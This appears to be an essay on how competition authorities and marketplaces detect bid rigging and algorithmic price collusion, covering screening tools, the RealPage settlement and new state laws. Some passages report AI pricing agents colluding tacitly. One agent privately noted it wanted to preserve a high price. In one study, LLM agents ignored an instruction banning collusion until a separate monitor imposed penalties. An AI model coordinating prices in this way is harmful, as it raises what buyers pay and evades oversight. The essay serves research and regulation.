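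The OECD describes a Swiss case that began with a screen. The competition authority, COMCO, calculated the coefficient of variation and the relative difference for road contracts in the See-Gaster region, but the results were inconclusive. COMCO suspected that only some firms and tenders were involved, so it picked out the most suspicious tenders and looked for a group of firms that kept bidding in them. It then checked whether the group faced other competitors in the region and whether its members took turns winning. Inspectors raided the firms and found evidence of an agreement. After an investigation from 2013 to 2016, COMCO fined eight firms a total of about 5 million francs for rigging bids between 2002 and 2009.

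In Brazil, screening results persuaded a judge to allow raids on 14 fire-protection companies, although Brazilian judges usually grant such warrants only after a firm has applied for leniency. The raids produced evidence that the companies had exchanged sensitive information. It is less clear whether the screen started the investigation. *Rigged bids, real costs* (2026), a policy paper by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, says that Brazil's screening program started what appears to be the same investigation, but according to the OECD, a buyer had first noticed that two bidders gave the same email address.

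A screen has occasionally supplied most of the proof. Mexico's competition authority found that suppliers of insulin and intravenous solutions had won public contracts at identical prices, taken turns winning and had similar market shares. Prices fell when a new competitor arrived. The country's Supreme Court upheld the fines in 2015. But the authority also had evidence that the companies knew each other, travelled together and communicated.

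An authority that relies on a screen in its final decision may have to explain how the screen works. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the annulment of a European Commission merger decision because the Commission had used a different economic model from the one it had shown the companies. The OECD expects the same reasoning to apply to cartels. Authorities that keep their screens secret can avoid this problem by using them only to find other evidence.

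Screens can also help an authority decide which cases not to pursue. Brazil's authority received so many complaints about petrol stations that it screened them, checking whether profit margins had risen, whether prices had become more uniform as margins rose, and whether margins in the city concerned had moved differently from those in the state. It rejected many of the complaints as groundless. This saves time, but it also means that the authority doesn't investigate cartels the screen misses.

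### The British tool

In 2017, the CMA released a free program that public buyers could run on their own tenders. The CMA's *Screening for cartels* (2017) presented it as a way to find out which tenders, if any, showed signs of bid rigging. According to the OECD, the program ran twelve tests, which covered the number and pattern of bids, the prices, and whether the bid documents showed signs of a shared file or little effort. It combined the results into one suspicion score.

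The CMA said that a high score was a reason to ask questions, not proof of a cartel. It was less careful about low scores, and in *Worried about bid rigging in the public sector* (2017) it told buyers who found nothing that they could "feel confident that your procurements are running as they should be".

The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells criticized the tool in a 2019 article whose title accused the CMA of "cheating at solitaire to sell fool's gold". He argued that a defective screen could give buyers a false impression of competition, and that publishing it showed cartels which patterns to avoid. He also objected to how the CMA distributed it. Each buyer ran a separate copy on its own data, so the program couldn't learn from cases found elsewhere. Its designers had set the tests and their weights from theory.

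Separate copies also limited what the tests could find. Suppose four firms divide up the work of four neighbouring councils, so that each firm always wins at a different council. A council that checks only its own records sees one contractor winning repeatedly, which could just mean that the contractor is good. The division of the market shows only when someone combines the four sets of records.

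The CMA withdrew the tool in January 2020. The OECD says one reason was the lack of a central set of procurement data, which supports part of Sanchez-Graells's criticism. The CMA has since built a new program, BRIT, which its own staff use. CMA pilots with government departments have begun to produce leads for investigators, but Britain still doesn't collect losing bids centrally. The CMA wants the government to require central collection, and it recommends publishing the results of screening while keeping the methods secret.

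The CMA estimates the cost of bid rigging by assuming that it affects 2% of public procurement. If the 2% figure is right, most flags from even a fairly accurate screen could be wrong, so CMA staff will still have to check them carefully.

### When there is no message to find

In 2023, the CMA fined ten demolition firms more than £60 million. One firm had sent a rival its own prices and told it to "go some 8% to 10% above this". A screen might have flagged the resulting bids, but the message showed that the firms had agreed on them.

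Investigators who raid two shops with separate pricing agents may find no evidence of an agreement. Each owner may have told an agent only to maximise profit, and each agent may have read only the other's public prices. In Tran and Yu's experiment, GPT-5.2 wrote in its private notes that it wanted to preserve a price of $1.81, but its rival never saw them. The OECD says tacit collusion is legal in most jurisdictions.

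Long before sellers used AI, American legal scholars disagreed about whether the law should punish firms that coordinate prices without an explicit agreement. Donald Turner argued in 1962 that courts should not punish firms merely for taking their rivals' likely reactions into account, because any sensible seller with few competitors does so and a court could hardly order a firm to ignore what it knows. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that firms choose to collude tacitly, so the law could treat their conduct as an agreement and use economic evidence to prove it. But as a judge in 2015, Posner ruled that a firm may raise its price in the hope that competitors will follow, as long as it doesn't communicate with them about it.

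Turner's objection is weaker for software, because a court can order a firm to change a program and then test whether the change worked. Harrington's *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018) proposed banning certain kinds of pricing program outright, without requiring proof of an agreement. He argued that an investigator cannot observe a manager's reasons for setting a high price, but can examine a program or test how it responds to rivals. Tran and Yu's forced price cuts are one way to run such a test.

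The regret audits that Hartline and colleagues propose would go further, since a program that priced badly could fail along with one that colluded.

The main argument for leaving independent adaptation alone is that competition depends on it. When a shop matches a rival's price cut, customers of both shops pay less, even if the expectation of being matched discourages other cuts. Tran and Yu calculated that competitive sellers also respond to a rival's cut, so a ban on matching would catch them too. A ban only on stronger responses would need a threshold that depended on the market.

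Such a law could also be unfair to shopkeepers. Fish and colleagues' results depended heavily on the wording of instructions, so a shopkeeper could break the law without intending to or knowing how to avoid it. This is a better argument against fines than against ordering the shopkeeper to change the program once a test has shown the problem.

### Pricing software that competitors share

Most American cases and new laws deal with an easier situation, in which competitors give their data to the same software company. The best-known case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that the government alleged that landlords had agreed to share confidential data through RealPage, and that each had agreed with RealPage to use software that both sides knew would align rents. The government did not accuse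 the landlords of fixing rents directly with one another. The software also had "guardrails" that could override its usual recommendation and tended to push rents up.

RealPage settled in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing (Rico, 2025), and a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether using the software in this way amounted to an illegal agreement. Davis Polk's *New laws regulating algorithmic pricing enacted in New York and California* reports that courts in other cases have disagreed about whether such arrangements are automatically illegal or whether a judge must weigh their effects.

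Under the settlement, RealPage generally can't use competing landlords' confidential data when it recommends a rent. It can train its models on such data only if the data are at least a year old and don't come from active leases. The software's limits on rent changes must apply equally to increases and decreases. If competing buildings with different owners have too little history of their own, RealPage can't fill the gaps with the same substitute data for each. This removes one way shared software can align prices even if nobody intends it to.

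The government has also settled with several of the landlords. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for one of them, Willow Bridge, would forbid it to agree with competitors, "expressly or tacitly", to use a particular pricing product. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (September 2026) announced terms for another, Pinnacle, that would let the government inspect the code of Pinnacle's own pricing software. That access could make a test with forced price cuts possible, though the settlement doesn't require one.

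States have also written new rules, which Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* summarises. The table compares some of them with the main federal law and a bill that was before the Senate in early 2026, as described in Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026).

| Rule | What it covers | Is proof of an agreement needed? |
|---|---|---|
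| Sherman Act, section 1 (federal) | Agreements that restrain trade | Yes |
| California's AB 325, in force since January 2026 | Pricing programs that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data | Yes, unless someone coerces another party into adopting the recommended price |
| Connecticut's rent-setting law, in force since January 2026 | Software that uses competitors' nonpublic data to advise landlords on rents or vacancies | No |
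| Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act (federal bill) | Sharing sensitive information through a pricing algorithm | The law would presume one |

None of these rules clearly covers two agents that run separately and read each other's public prices. California's definition doesn't require the data to be confidential, so it might include two shops that use the same program to track each other's prices. But without coercion, someone would still have to prove a conspiracy, and Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* suggests the law may therefore add little to what was already illegal.

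California has made it easier to start a lawsuit. A complaint now needs only to make a conspiracy plausible and doesn't have to rule out independent action. A flag from a statistical screen could help a plaintiff meet that standard, but not win the case. New Jersey's new rent law, which takes effect in July 2027, may reach further because it prohibits some forms of "parallel pricing coordination".

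European Union law also distinguishes between contacting competitors and observing them. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination. In a 1975 case about sugar producers, the Court of Justice held that firms may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do or are likely to do, but may not contact them, directly or indirectly, to influence their conduct. In a 1993 case about wood pulp, it held that similar prices prove coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation, a standard that few screens could meet.

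Contact through software can be enough to establish collusion. In 2016, the court considered a Lithuanian booking system whose operator had sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. It ruled that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they distanced themselves from the cap. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a pricing algorithm remains under the control of the firm that uses it. A firm therefore can't escape liability by blaming its software, but an authority still has to show more than high prices.

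### Rules that a marketplace could set

Private buyers and marketplaces can act on weaker evidence because they choose their own terms of business. The OECD reports that Deutsche Bahn, Germany's national railway, identifies markets where cartels are likely and requires its suppliers there to run programmes that help staff follow competition law, even if it suspects no particular supplier. Canada's competition authority offers buyers a ten-minute questionnaire that estimates the risk of collusion in a planned tender and suggests ways to reduce it before anyone bids.

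A marketplace for AI agents could write rules as a poker site does, but telling the agents the rules may not be enough. *Institutional AI* tested this with language models that chose how much to produce. Without any rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs. Adding a ban to the agents' instructions did not reliably reduce it. When a separate program looked for evidence of coordination and imposed penalties under published rules, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs.

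A marketplace that punished correlated bids could fine two honest firms for using the same model. If it closed their accounts, it would repeat the poker sites' problem of wrongful bans, and the harm would be greater for a firm that depended on the marketplace for most of its sales. A milder response, suggested by Hartline and colleagues, would be to recommend only audited pricing programs.

A marketplace can also make collusion less profitable without accusing anyone, as PokerStars did when it changed how its tournaments paid out. It could change agents' names, as Idowu and colleagues propose, and give sellers with lower prices more exposure to buyers.

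Calvano and colleagues' two-seller market illustrates the possible effect of extra exposure. When both sellers charge the monopoly price of $1.925, a seller can normally gain at most about 0.07 per potential buyer by cutting its price. If the marketplace showed buyers only the cheapest offer, a cut to $1.90 would gain about 0.20. But the rival could also retaliate more severely, because an undercut seller would sell nothing. If the rival priced at cost for one round, the first seller would lose about 0.34. That threat would still deter a seller that valued next round's profit at least 60% as much as this round's, so showing only the cheapest offer might not end tacit collusion.

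Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied such rules in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, using theory and simulations with Q-learners. They found that rewarding price cuts with more exposure could help buyers even when sellers colluded. In the simulations, however, the full benefit could require rules that considered past prices and treated sellers unequally. For example, a seller that had cut its price could keep some of its advantage in the next round, which would protect it from retaliation.

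A marketplace can apply these rules using only the prices it already has, but it needs an incentive to lower prices. In the simulations, the marketplace could gain along with its buyers. A real marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale might earn more from high prices, particularly if its customers have nowhere else to go.
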